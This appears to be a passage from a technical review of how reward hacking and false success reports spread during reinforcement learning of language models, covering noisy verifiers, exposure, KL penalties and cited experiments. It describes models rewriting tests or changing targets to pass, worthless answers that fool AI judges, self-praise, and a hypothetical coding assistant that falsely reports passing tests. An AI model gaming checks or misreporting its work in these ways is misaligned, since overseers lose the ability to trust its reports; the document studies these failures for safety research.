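A run can end before it reaches the end point, though. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the same experiments scored 20.8 without errors. When J was 0.3, the score was 16.0 if most errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false acceptances. The condition also has exceptions. In a study by Lv and colleagues in the review, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of rewards, even though J was still 0.4.

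If trainers know the error rates, they can correct for random errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write ρ₀ for the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts and ρ₁ for the share of correct answers that it rejects. Their "backward" correction replaces each reward R with

(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

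For example, if ρ₀ is 0.1 and ρ₁ is 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. Correct answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0.

GRPO would cancel this correction if trainers applied it to the raw rewards, because shifting and scaling every reward by the same amounts leaves the advantages unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore apply it after GRPO computes the advantages. Their "forward" correction needs only ρ₁, which they estimate by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker wrongly rejected answers because of their format. With real evaluators, the gains were between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

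These corrections would not remove the coding assistant's incentive. They assume that the evaluator is equally likely to accept any wrong response, but the incentive exists because the evaluator accepts false reports more often than honest failures. With the rates above, the backward correction would increase the gap from 0.02 to about 0.03 and the noise by the same factor, so T* would not change. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains when errors depend on a response's content.

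### When systematic errors grow, and when they don't

The clearest comparison of random and systematic checker errors comes from Egashira and colleagues, who trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic for 500 steps of 256 responses. When trained with an accurate checker, the model answered 85.6% of test questions correctly. With a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, it reached 82.2%. With a checker that accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number.

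The overall error rate at the start would not have predicted this result. When the checker accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, the model began to collapse and then partly recovered. At 50%, it didn't exploit the word at all, perhaps because learning to solve the problems soon earned more reward.

This is reward hacking of a simple rule, so nobody acquires a false belief. The bias was also large. A response containing "python" always earned 1, while the starting model answered only about 20% of questions correctly, so the initial gap was roughly 0.8. That is 40 times the coding assistant's gap, so the push stands out from the noise with only 1/1,600 as many samples of the behavior. At the coding assistant's values, the push would still be less than half the size of the noise after 128,000 episodes, the length of this run. The experiment therefore shows what systematic errors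 can do, but it doesn't test whether a very weak bias accumulates.

Gupta and Joshi generally find, across the studies they review, that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong acceptances that the model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or destroy its performance. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so this pattern may be less general than the number of studies suggests.

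Whether a particular run finds an exploit can still depend on chance. In an experiment the review describes, Li and colleagues trained a model on mathematics using yes-or-no verdicts from an AI judge. Five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly into submitting empty answers that the judge accepted. So one run that avoids an exploit is weak evidence that the exploit isn't there.

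Some systematic errors do not grow. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on MBPP, whose original tests accept certain wrong programs every time they appear. Zhang compared these runs with a second set that used a different suite, with about a hundred tests per problem instead of three. Zhang fixed the main predictions and analyses before collecting the data.

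Training on the original tests produced 8.4 points more reward, but performance on new problems was only 0.2 points worse, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. Programs that failed the larger suite made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of the 400-step runs and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. A later audit judged only about half of these programs to be wrong, and most of the others had failed because of defects in the larger suite.

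The errors were persistent, so they could not average out, but they did little to favor wrong programs over correct ones. Both received a reward of 1 if they passed, so Δ between them was zero. The copied hints studied by Moya and colleagues also earned no more than correct answers and still became dominant, but they were already a majority of accepted responses when training began.

Zhang also ran two other models for 800 steps and found no growth in the share of groups in which every accepted program was wrong. The more informative run could reliably detect an increase of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps, or about 3.4 points over the run. The result therefore rules out rapid takeover in that model, but the run could not have detected a start as slow as the coding assistant's under the plain gradient. The programs Zhang studied were also ordinary failed attempts, with no sign that the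 models were trying to pass the tests by deception.

### How the update can depart from the expected gradient

The crossover formula assumes that training sums independent gradient samples. Real training methods differ from this in several ways, some of which can move a policy even when Δ is zero.

Trainers often make several updates from the same batch. Four updates from 256 responses reuse the same sampling noise, so T should count distinct episodes, not updates. Repeated tasks cause a similar problem, because an evaluator that misjudges a task may do so every time the task appears. If the score gap between false and honest reports varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, it would take about 225 different tasks for an average gap of 0.02 to equal its standard error, however many times the model attempted each one.

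Reusing a batch also introduces clipping. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that produced the responses, so GRPO weights each token (a word or piece of a word) by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Clipping stops an update from pushing this ratio further once it leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2. A token that starts with a probability of 0.9 can reach the lower limit but not the upper one, which would require a probability of 1.08. Clipping therefore limits decreases in likely tokens more than increases. Under random rewards, this asymmetry favors whatever the model already does often. A token with a probability of 0.001 can reach both limits, so it gets no such advantage.

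Adam divides the push and the noise by the same number, so to a first approximation T* stays the same. But when the gradient is mostly noise, a noisier evaluator makes that number larger, and the push moves the policy less at each step. Adam computes the number from a running estimate that includes the current gradient, so it shrinks an unusually large gradient slightly more than the rest. If a rare behavior produces occasional large gradients in its favor and many small ones against it, Adam could make the behavior less likely even when the expected gradient is zero. This effect should usually be small, because one step contributes little to the estimate.

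### The dispute over random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. The model of Rad and colleagues predicts no systematic change from random rewards, because every behavior then has the same expected reward.

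They attribute the gain to clipping, which they argue strengthens habits that were already common after pre-training. One such habit was reasoning by writing Python code without running it. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterward, whatever the quality of the rewards, and accuracy rose with it. Llama and OLMo models either lacked the habit or did worse when they used it, and Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards helped those models little or harmed them.

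*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a rebuttal, explains the accuracy gains differently, presenting evidence that the model had seen the test problems during pre-training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this account and identifies network layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

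*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation, arguing that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal and that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely its responses vary. It also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family and links them to how strong each model already was. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and Gupta and Joshi regard the cause as unresolved.

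For the coding assistant, the change in the model's habits is more relevant than the change in its accuracy. Contamination can explain why the model gave more correct answers, but it explains less directly why the model wrote code more often. Code writing rose from 65% to over 90% without earning any extra reward. But it was already common, and none of the proposed explanations gives a reason to expect random rewards to spread false reports that start at 0.1%. If lower entropy concentrates the policy on its usual responses, false reports would probably become rarer.

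If a model already claims success after most of its failures, its false reports are more likely to increase even when the evaluator gives them no advantage. An increase alone therefore wouldn't show that the reward favors them. A trainer could estimate how much the training method contributes by itself by doing a second run from the same starting model with random rewards.

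## How often a rare behaviour must be sampled before it grows

The estimates so far assume that the coding assistant keeps making false reports. Language models usually train on their own samples (on-policy training), so an update can directly strengthen only the responses in the current batch. If each training step uses 256 attempts at hard tasks and one attempt in a thousand ends in a false report, about 77% of steps contain none. The evaluator accepts 32% of false reports, so one is rewarded about once every 12 steps. For a behavior a thousand times rarer, the average wait would be about 12,000 steps, and a run could easily end before the first reward.

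### The exploration argument

In an early forum debate about whether reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward, one participant used this limit to argue that it often doesn't. In the participant's example, a glitch in StarCraft would give AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the game, a million points for a specific sequence of 300 actions, more than it could earn through skillful play. AlphaStar would almost certainly never perform the sequence by accident, so nothing would push it toward the glitch.

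A longer run doesn't necessarily help, because the chance of trying anything else can shrink exponentially as training concentrates the policy on strategies that already work. Suppose the chance of finding the glitch is one in a thousand at the first step and falls by 1% with each step. The chances then add up to no more than 0.1, however long the run, so about nine runs in ten never find it.

Another participant doubted that exploration is the main obstacle. Rewards are rarely perfect, so even an agent that does roughly what its designers want already earns some reward for behaviour they didn't intend. Training can reinforce that behaviour even if the agent never finds an unusual glitch.

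Both points are sound, and which matters more depends on how far the misleading behavior is from what the model already does. A false report of success is very close, because the model already writes "the tests passed" after every real success and only has to write it once after a failure. Forging a convincing test log takes several unusual steps in a row, which makes it more like the StarCraft glitch.

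The debate also included a more speculative case, in which an agent understands its own training. If it had been trained to collect raspberries, it might avoid a blueberry that gives 100 times the reward, because eating it would change what the agent wants. Critics replied that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the reward, and would probably take the blueberry. This dispute doesn't affect the coding example, because the assistant there already makes false reports.

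### What happens when a group misses the behavior

Most of the groups that GRPO samples won't contain a rare response. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive how often a group changes the policy without containing the response in question. Let μ be the probability that a response earns the reward, and let τ be the probability that it earns the reward and is of the rare kind. For a group of N responses, the probability of such a miss is

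(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term is the chance that the group contains no rewarded response of the rare kind. The other two terms exclude groups in which all or none of the responses earned the reward, because those groups produce no update.

Plyusov and colleagues were studying rare correct solutions, but the formula applies equally to rare false reports that the evaluator accepts. Suppose the evaluator scores each response 0 or 1 and accepts 30% of all responses. For the coding assistant, μ is then 0.30 and τ is 0.00032. With groups of two, 42% of groups update the policy without containing an accepted false report. With groups of eight, 94% do, and with groups of 32, 99% do. These larger groups produce more updates but still almost never contain the rare response. Even with 2,000 responses to each prompt, about 53% of groups would update the policy without containing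 one.

Updates from groups that miss the rare behaviour can make it rarer. In the model that Plyusov and colleagues analyse, rewarded responses in the group gain probability, and some of that probability can come from rewarded kinds of response that the group missed. They simulated a policy with 128,000 possible responses, 10,000 of them correct. With medium-sized groups, the total probability of a correct response rose quickly, but most of it ended up on a small subset of the correct responses.

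A rare behavior can therefore lose a little probability in most steps and gain much more in the few steps when it is sampled and rewarded. The expected gradient averages over both kinds of step, but a run that never samples the behavior includes only the small decreases.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues express an exploit's exposure as the number of rewarded instances to expect per step at the start of training:

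exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate.

Here N is the number of responses in a training step, and propensity is the share of the starting model's responses that contain the exploit. For the coding assistant, exposure is 256 × 0.001 × 0.32, or about 0.08.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts which exploit a model will learn. They collected 14 kinds of worthless mathematics answer that sometimes deceive AI judges but would not fool a person. These include a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer correct. They measured false-positive rates by submitting each answer to each judge on 471 problems, and estimated propensity from 4,000 responses by the starting model.

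Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses were such answers, so even a judge that accepted them all would give an exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore planted them by replacing some of 2,000 correct answers from the model with worthless ones and fine-tuning the model on the result. Each kind of worthless answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the model so that every kind received every share once. This let them separate how often the model gives an answer from how readily the judge accepts it.

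They then did 36 main runs with seven judges. Each run lasted 300 steps of 256 responses. They counted an exploit as established when its share of test answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row. At least one exploit became established in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first to do so was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs and the highest propensity in only two.

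Planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in these runs, far more than a developer would overlook. Six further runs used only two kinds of planted answer, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. In one of these runs, the model claimed to have used an "advanced algorithm" in 2.1% of its responses, and the judge accepted the claim 61% of the time. The model appealed to unnamed theorems in only 0.6% of responses, but the judge accepted 90% of these appeals. The algorithm claim had an exposure of 3.3, compared with 1.4 for the appeal to theorems, and it took hold first. Exposure correctly predicted which exploit would take hold first in all six runs.

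A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether models would exploit it. One judge, fine-tuned to check answers, correctly judged 97.9% of the model's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. But it accepted the lone "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one.

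### How many rewards it took

In the main runs, no exploit became established if its starting exposure was below 1.92 rewarded responses per step. Among the 21 runs that used hard problems and planted answers, 13 had at least one exploit above that level, and 12 of those 13 ended in exploitation, while none of the other eight did. The three runs without planted answers also showed no exploitation within 300 steps. In a separate check against a judge known to be vulnerable, a model without planted answers gave 5 worthless answers in 76,800 attempts.

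The threshold of 1.92 rewards per step probably reflects the length of the run rather than a natural limit. The model had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for an exploit before it became established. At 1.92 rewards per step, a run of 300 steps would supply 576, within that range. If an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards, lower exposure (fewer rewards per step) would delay its onset, the step at which it becomes established, and a longer run might have lowered the apparent threshold. This would also explain why, as noted earlier, onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

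Exposure alone was not enough to make an exploit spread. Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, exploits with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. GRPO therefore gave an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

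A behavior with a low starting exposure can also benefit from an earlier exploit. In three of the six runs with two planted answers, the second kind had a starting exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46, yet it became established 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end. Once the first exploit filled most of each group, the average acceptance rate approached that exploit's own rate, so only an answer that the judge accepted even more often could still gain. In another run, the model had already stopped giving the answer that the judge would have rewarded more, and the first exploit stayed dominant. This is a small-scale example of the exploration argument.

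### Rare exploits that enter through training data

Lyu and colleagues planted exploits on purpose, but developers can also leave them in by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with an arithmetic game in which a player combines a few numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. The model receives one Python file with the problem and another with the test, and has to return both. It can pass by solving the problem, changing the target to a number it can reach, or rewriting the test to accept any answer. A separate check, which doesn't affect the reward, records whether the model really solved the problem. These exploits are reward hacking, but they don't necessarily involve deception.

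The researchers first applied reinforcement learning to eight off-the-shelf models. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the game, even though cheating would have earned full reward on every problem they failed to solve. A large and reliable reward was evidently not enough to teach cheating to models that rarely or never tried it.

The next experiment began with a common form of fine-tuning, in which a model imitates a stronger one. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, o4-mini had cheated by changing the test after failing to find a solution. Filtering by test results could not remove these examples because they had passed.

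After this fine-tuning, the models that had previously played fairly still cheated on almost no problems when reinforcement learning began. Most of them then learned to cheat, typically within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached rates of 80% to 90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. But Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B remained near zero throughout. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain this, but they didn't isolate the cause.

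How the models cheated also fits the idea that training amplifies what a model already samples. Both models could cheat by changing the problem or by rewriting the test, and the two methods earned the same reward. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples of cheating in this fine-tuning, always changed the problem, usually by replacing the target with the result of its own failed calculation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned from o4-mini's examples, almost always rewrote the test.

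To measure the effect of contamination directly, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating examples. Cheating rose most slowly with 5% in all three models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cheating rate eventually reached about 80% with every share, so the share affected only how fast it rose. In the two Qwen models, the share also affected the final level. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, leveled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at 45% or more with the larger ones.

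Llama-3.2-3B had stayed below 20% after training on the larger set, which contained nearly twice as many cheating examples as the 5% set but also far more honest ones. For a model of this size, the proportion of cheating examples may therefore matter more than their number. The comparison is only suggestive, because the total amount of training also differed.

### How the size of the reward affects onset

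If onset depends on how quickly rewards accumulate, a larger reward should make it come earlier. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) varied the reward while training Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on open-ended tasks. One AI judge scored the quality of each response, and another added a fixed bonus if the response contained a chosen feature. The features were particular words or phrases, a warm closing tone, a rigid format, and praise for the response itself.

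The second judge is designed to reward these features, so the model can exploit the judge without deceiving it. Self-praise comes closest to deception, because the model claims that its answer meets the user's needs whether or not it does.

The researchers tested each feature on two task sets, instruction following and medical questions. With a bonus of 0.5, reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, with onset between steps 68 and 478. They defined onset as the point when the total reward had clearly separated from the quality score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

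| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Onset | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Warm closing tone | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Particular words or phrases | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words or phrases | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Rigid format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |

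The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good responses. Features with low values took much longer to spread. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature that often accompanies good work spreads partly because training reinforces that work. This resembles the leakage between behaviors that Moya and colleagues describe. With only six settings, though, other differences between the features, including how common each one was at the start, could produce the same pattern.

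Hacking did not appear when the bonus rewarded a warm tone in the instruction tasks or a rigid format in the medical ones. Wang and colleagues think the model used these features too rarely to discover the bonus in time, and much longer training might change the result. This explanation fits the evidence on exposure, but they didn't test it by extending the runs or planting the features.

For two of the settings, they repeated the training with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The table gives the onset and the step at which the feature's prevalence reached 20%.

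| Bonus | Phrases in medical answers: onset | Phrases: 20% prevalence | Format in instruction tasks: onset | Format: 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 139 | 316 | 171 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 93 | 301 | 171 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 80 | 262 | 169 |

The plain-gradient law predicts that a bonus more than three times as large should cut the time to less than a third. For the phrases, the time to 20% fell only from 139 steps to 80. GRPO's rescaling probably explains part of the difference, because a larger bonus also increases the spread of rewards within a group.

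The size of the bonus made almost no difference to the format's prevalence. Wang and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since Qwen3-4B produced the format only 66% of the time when explicitly asked for it, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The result could also mean that something other than the bonus was spreading the format. The earlier onset with a bonus of 1.0 may come partly from how onset is defined, because a larger bonus separates the two scores at a lower prevalence.

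Wang and colleagues also used six of these runs to test whether an AI agent could later work out from the training logs when hacking began. The agent saw the prompts, the grading criteria, the responses and the total reward, but not the separate quality score. It compared responses from different stages of training, guessed what the exploit was, and then searched for when it began to spread. The best version recognized hacking in all six runs and missed the reference onsets by an average of 20 steps. Most of this error came from the format run, where the change was gradual. General-purpose coding agents missed by an average of 33 to 70 steps. A simpler monitor that judged each step's samples separately failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs.

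A single response with a friendly closing phrase looks harmless, so it makes sense that comparing stages helped. But every run in the test contained hacking, so the test didn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent also searched for exploits that had already become common, which is easier than noticing one that occurs at a rate of 0.1%.

### An extrapolation to unplanted behavior

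The counts from Lyu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how long an exploit would take to grow if nobody had planted it, though this extrapolates far beyond the 300 steps they observed. At the original model's exposure of 0.03, collecting 234 to 804 rewards would take about 7,800 to 26,800 steps, or roughly 2 to 7 million responses. Their fitted line relating exposure to onset gives about 10,400 steps.

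The range could be too high because it assumes a constant rate of reward. In the main runs, the model collected rewards for the first exploit at 1.2 to 2.6 times the starting rate, since the exploit was already becoming more common before it counted as established. Shared parameters could also make an exploit more common before it earns any reward. The count of 234 to 804 applies to one learning rate and one batch size. A higher learning rate would increase the effect of each reward, and averaging over a larger batch would reduce it.

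The reasons to think the range is too low are stronger. The exposure is 0.03 only if all 14 kinds of answer count as one exploit and the judge accepts every instance. The judges in the core experiments accepted about 15% of such answers early in training. At that rate, reaching the same count would take about 53,000 to 182,000 steps, even if all 14 kinds reinforced one another.

The exploit would also have to persist through thousands of steps while the model learned other things. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that this kind of training can make successful behaviors too rare for later training to find and reinforce. On an instruction-following test, one model's success rate on a single attempt rose by 6.5%, while its best result from 32 attempts fell by 9.8%. Over a long run, the model would probably also get better at the hard problems, so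 the exploit would compete with more successes, as it did on the easy problems where it never spread.

A behaviour's starting frequency may not even predict which of several runs will reach a high rate of it first. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 coding runs and found that a model that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point of hacking in half its attempts. The order of the tasks, the number of attempts per task, the learning rate and chance all affected the timing.

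The extrapolation also assumes that each reward spreads a natural exploit as much as it spread the planted ones. In the runs with two planted answers, the judge accepted 61% to 90% of responses that used the first exploit to take hold, compared with 21% to 22% of the starting model's responses overall. In the arithmetic game, cheating turned a reward of 0 into a reward of 1, and the smallest bonus that Wang and colleagues used was 0.3. These advantages are all much larger than a tiny natural bias like the coding assistant's, which gains only 0.02. The assistant's exposure of 0.08 is higher than the 0.03 in the extrapolation, but each false report reinforces the behaviour much less than a planted exploit did.

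## How far a KL penalty lets the behaviour spread

A KL penalty is a standard way to oppose the growth of a misleading behavior, and it may make the behavior level off even after it has started to spread. The level it reaches depends on the ratio of the reward bias Δ to the penalty's weight β, and modest changes in that ratio can determine whether the behavior stays rare or becomes dominant.

### The limit set by the penalty

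With a KL penalty, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the divergence between the policy and the reference model. The divergence is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, where π_ref is the reference model's probability. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. This requires r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where r is the reward, to be the same for every response. Solving for π gives

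π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes this result as tilting the reference policy toward high-reward responses, with β as the price of movement.

In the two-response model, dividing the probability of a false report by that of an honest one cancels Z(x). The odds of a false report therefore rise by a factor of exp(Δ/β) and then stop rising. For the coding assistant, Δ is 0.02 and false reports start at 0.1%.

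| β | Increase in the odds | Final rate of false reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.22 times | 0.12% |
| 0.01 | 7.4 times | 0.73% |
| 0.003 | about 790 times | 44% |
| 0.001 | about 490 million times | over 99.99% |

A β of 0.001 sets no practical limit. If the assistant reported success after every failure, its divergence from the reference model would be ln(1,000), or about 6.9. The penalty would then be 0.0069, roughly a third of the 0.02 that the false reports earn.

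The penalty also leaves the initial push intact. Adding it to the plain-gradient law gives

dz/dt = η p(1 − p)[Δ − β(z − z₀)],

where z is the log-odds of a false report and z₀ is its value in the reference model. At the start, z equals z₀ and the penalty has no effect, so the first update is the same as it would be without one. The opposition grows as z rises, until it cancels the push at z₀ + Δ/β. If the developer later lowers β, growth resumes. The penalty can even work in the other direction. If other training makes false reports rarer than they were in the reference model, the penalty pushes them back up.

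### What the average gap leaves out

Using the factor exp(Δ/β) means assuming that all false reports have one expected reward and all honest reports have another. This is reasonable if chance determines which false reports the evaluator accepts. If their wording determines which are accepted, the same average reward gap can lead to very different limits on how far false reporting spreads.

Suppose the evaluator scores each report 0 or 1 according to its exact text, and accepts 32% of false reports and 30% of honest ones. Accepted reports earn the same reward whether they are honest or false, so the penalty formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. However small β is, the odds of a false report rise by a factor of at most about 1.07 (0.32/0.30), because the policy can earn full reward by giving honest reports that the evaluator accepts.

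Now suppose that every honest account of failure earns exactly 0.30 in partial credit, while the wording still determines which false reports earn 1. An honest report can no longer earn full reward, and an accepted false one earns 0.70 more. With β at 0.1, the odds of a false report can rise by a factor of about 350, which takes the rate from 0.1% to 26%. Almost all of these reports would use wording that the evaluator accepts.

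The average gap is 0.02 in both cases. To estimate the limit for a real run, a developer needs to know how the highest rewards for misleading responses compare with the highest rewards for honest ones, and whether the model can learn which wordings succeed.

### When the reference model moves

A fixed reference model may hold back useful learning in a long run, because a policy that has learned a lot is also far from where it started. Some developers therefore replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. Each replacement resets the divergence to zero, so the odds of a false report can rise by another factor of exp(Δ/β). After n intervals, the odds can have risen by a factor of up to exp(nΔ/β), the same limit as for a single interval with β divided by n.

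DeepSeek used this method to train its reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company trained R1-Zero, the version trained only by reinforcement learning, for 10,400 steps with β at 0.001, and replaced the reference model every 400 steps. According to the paper, the policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and replacing the reference model balances room for exploration against stability. ProRL, Nvidia's 2025 method for prolonged training, also resets its reference model.

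DeepSeek's β was so small that most of the coding assistant's reports could become false within the first interval, if 400 steps were enough. Replacing the reference model matters more when β is larger. With β at 0.1, a fixed reference model would hold false reports at 0.12%. With replacements, if the policy reached equilibrium in each of 26 intervals, the odds of a false report would rise by a factor of exp(5.2), or about 181, and the rate would reach about 15%.

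That figure is an upper limit. Under the replicator law with η set to 1, the policy approaches equilibrium within a few dozen steps, well inside the 400-step interval. Under the plain gradient, a behavior this rare needs far more than 400 steps. After 10,400 steps, false reports would reach about 0.114% with a fixed reference model, and about 0.126% with either regular replacement or no penalty at all. Frequent replacement thus removes almost all of the penalty's effect on slow growth, because each interval ends before the penalty grows large enough to matter.

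DeepSeek also saw reward hacking in a later training stage, which kept most of the earlier settings and used a reward model trained to predict which answers people would find helpful. The reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. The company therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. The paper doesn't report whether the hacked responses misled anyone, but a small KL penalty evidently did not stop the reward hacking.

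### Recipes without a penalty

Some recent training recipes drop the penalty, which removes even the theoretical limit. The best-known is *DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It argues that a model learning to reason at length is supposed to move far from its starting point, so restricting that movement is unnecessary.

DAPO trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to a score of 50 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 30 for ordinary GRPO. The paper reports the score as each change is added, but not for removing the KL penalty, so it doesn't show how much the removal contributed.

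DAPO compares final answers with known solutions because policies often hack reward models. This avoids one source of misleading behavior. A company that uses the same method but replaces the known solutions with an AI judge has no KL penalty to limit divergence, and it adds an evaluator that the policy can mislead.

*CFPO* (2026), a method for reasoning about images, was developed for use with both GRPO and the penalty-free DAPO. According to *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dropping the penalty encourages exploration but may let the policy drift into incoherent or irrelevant output. These examples show that penalty-free training is in use, but it is unclear how common it is among the largest developers, who often keep such details private.

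DAPO keeps clipping, which limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move. Clipping compares the policy with the recent version that produced the batch, so the allowed range moves along with the policy. DAPO also raises the upper limit on a token's probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can grow faster. If every batch pushed a token to the limit, its probability could rise from 0.1% to over 50% in 35 batches under the old limit and 26 under the new one. The coding assistant's false reports would become more common much too slowly for either limit to matter.

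### Why β values are hard to compare

A β of 0.001 can be a strong penalty in one training setup and a negligible one in another, partly because of response length. The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. For a response of 1,000 tokens with the same reward, applying β to that sum makes the penalty 1,000 times as large as applying it to the average per token. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that PPO usually subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token, which may discourage long responses, while GRPO adds an estimate of the divergence directly to the quantity it optimizes.

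GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, which has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by σ. If the evaluator gives rewards of 0 or 1 and accepts 30% of responses, σ is about 0.46, so a β of 0.1 acts like 0.046. A gap of 0.02 then raises the odds of a false report by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.2. If the evaluator accepts only 5% of responses, the factor is about 2.5. The penalty is therefore weaker on hard prompts, which is where Lyu and colleagues found that exploits took hold.

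The way GRPO estimates the divergence changes the formula as well. When a trainer differentiates the estimate used by DeepSeek on fresh samples, the result is, on average, the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. In the two-response model, the equilibrium condition becomes

p(1 − p)Δ = β(p − p₀).

With β at 0.1, false reports would level off at 0.125% instead of the 0.122% given by the exponential formula. With β at 0.001, they would level off at about 95%. The larger penalty still keeps false reports close to their starting rate and the smaller one still lets them become the large majority, but the exponential formula only approximates what GRPO does.

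### Over-optimization and distance

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic evidence on the penalty's practical value. Collecting human ratings throughout training would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then trained a language model to score well with the smaller ones.

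As the policy moved away from its starting point, the large model's score first rose and then fell, even though the policy was getting better at earning the reward it was training on. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at exp(a/b). On this curve, a policy has lost everything it gained once its divergence is e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's comparisons as the measure of quality.

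Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting policy, penalized policies earned more of the reward they were trained on but scored no higher on the large model. The penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of large-model score against distance, much as ending the run early would have. Gao and colleagues warned that this result may depend heavily on other training settings. The experiment used the large model's scores in place of human judgments, so the decline in those scores is evidence of reward hacking, but it didn't test whether people would have been deceived.

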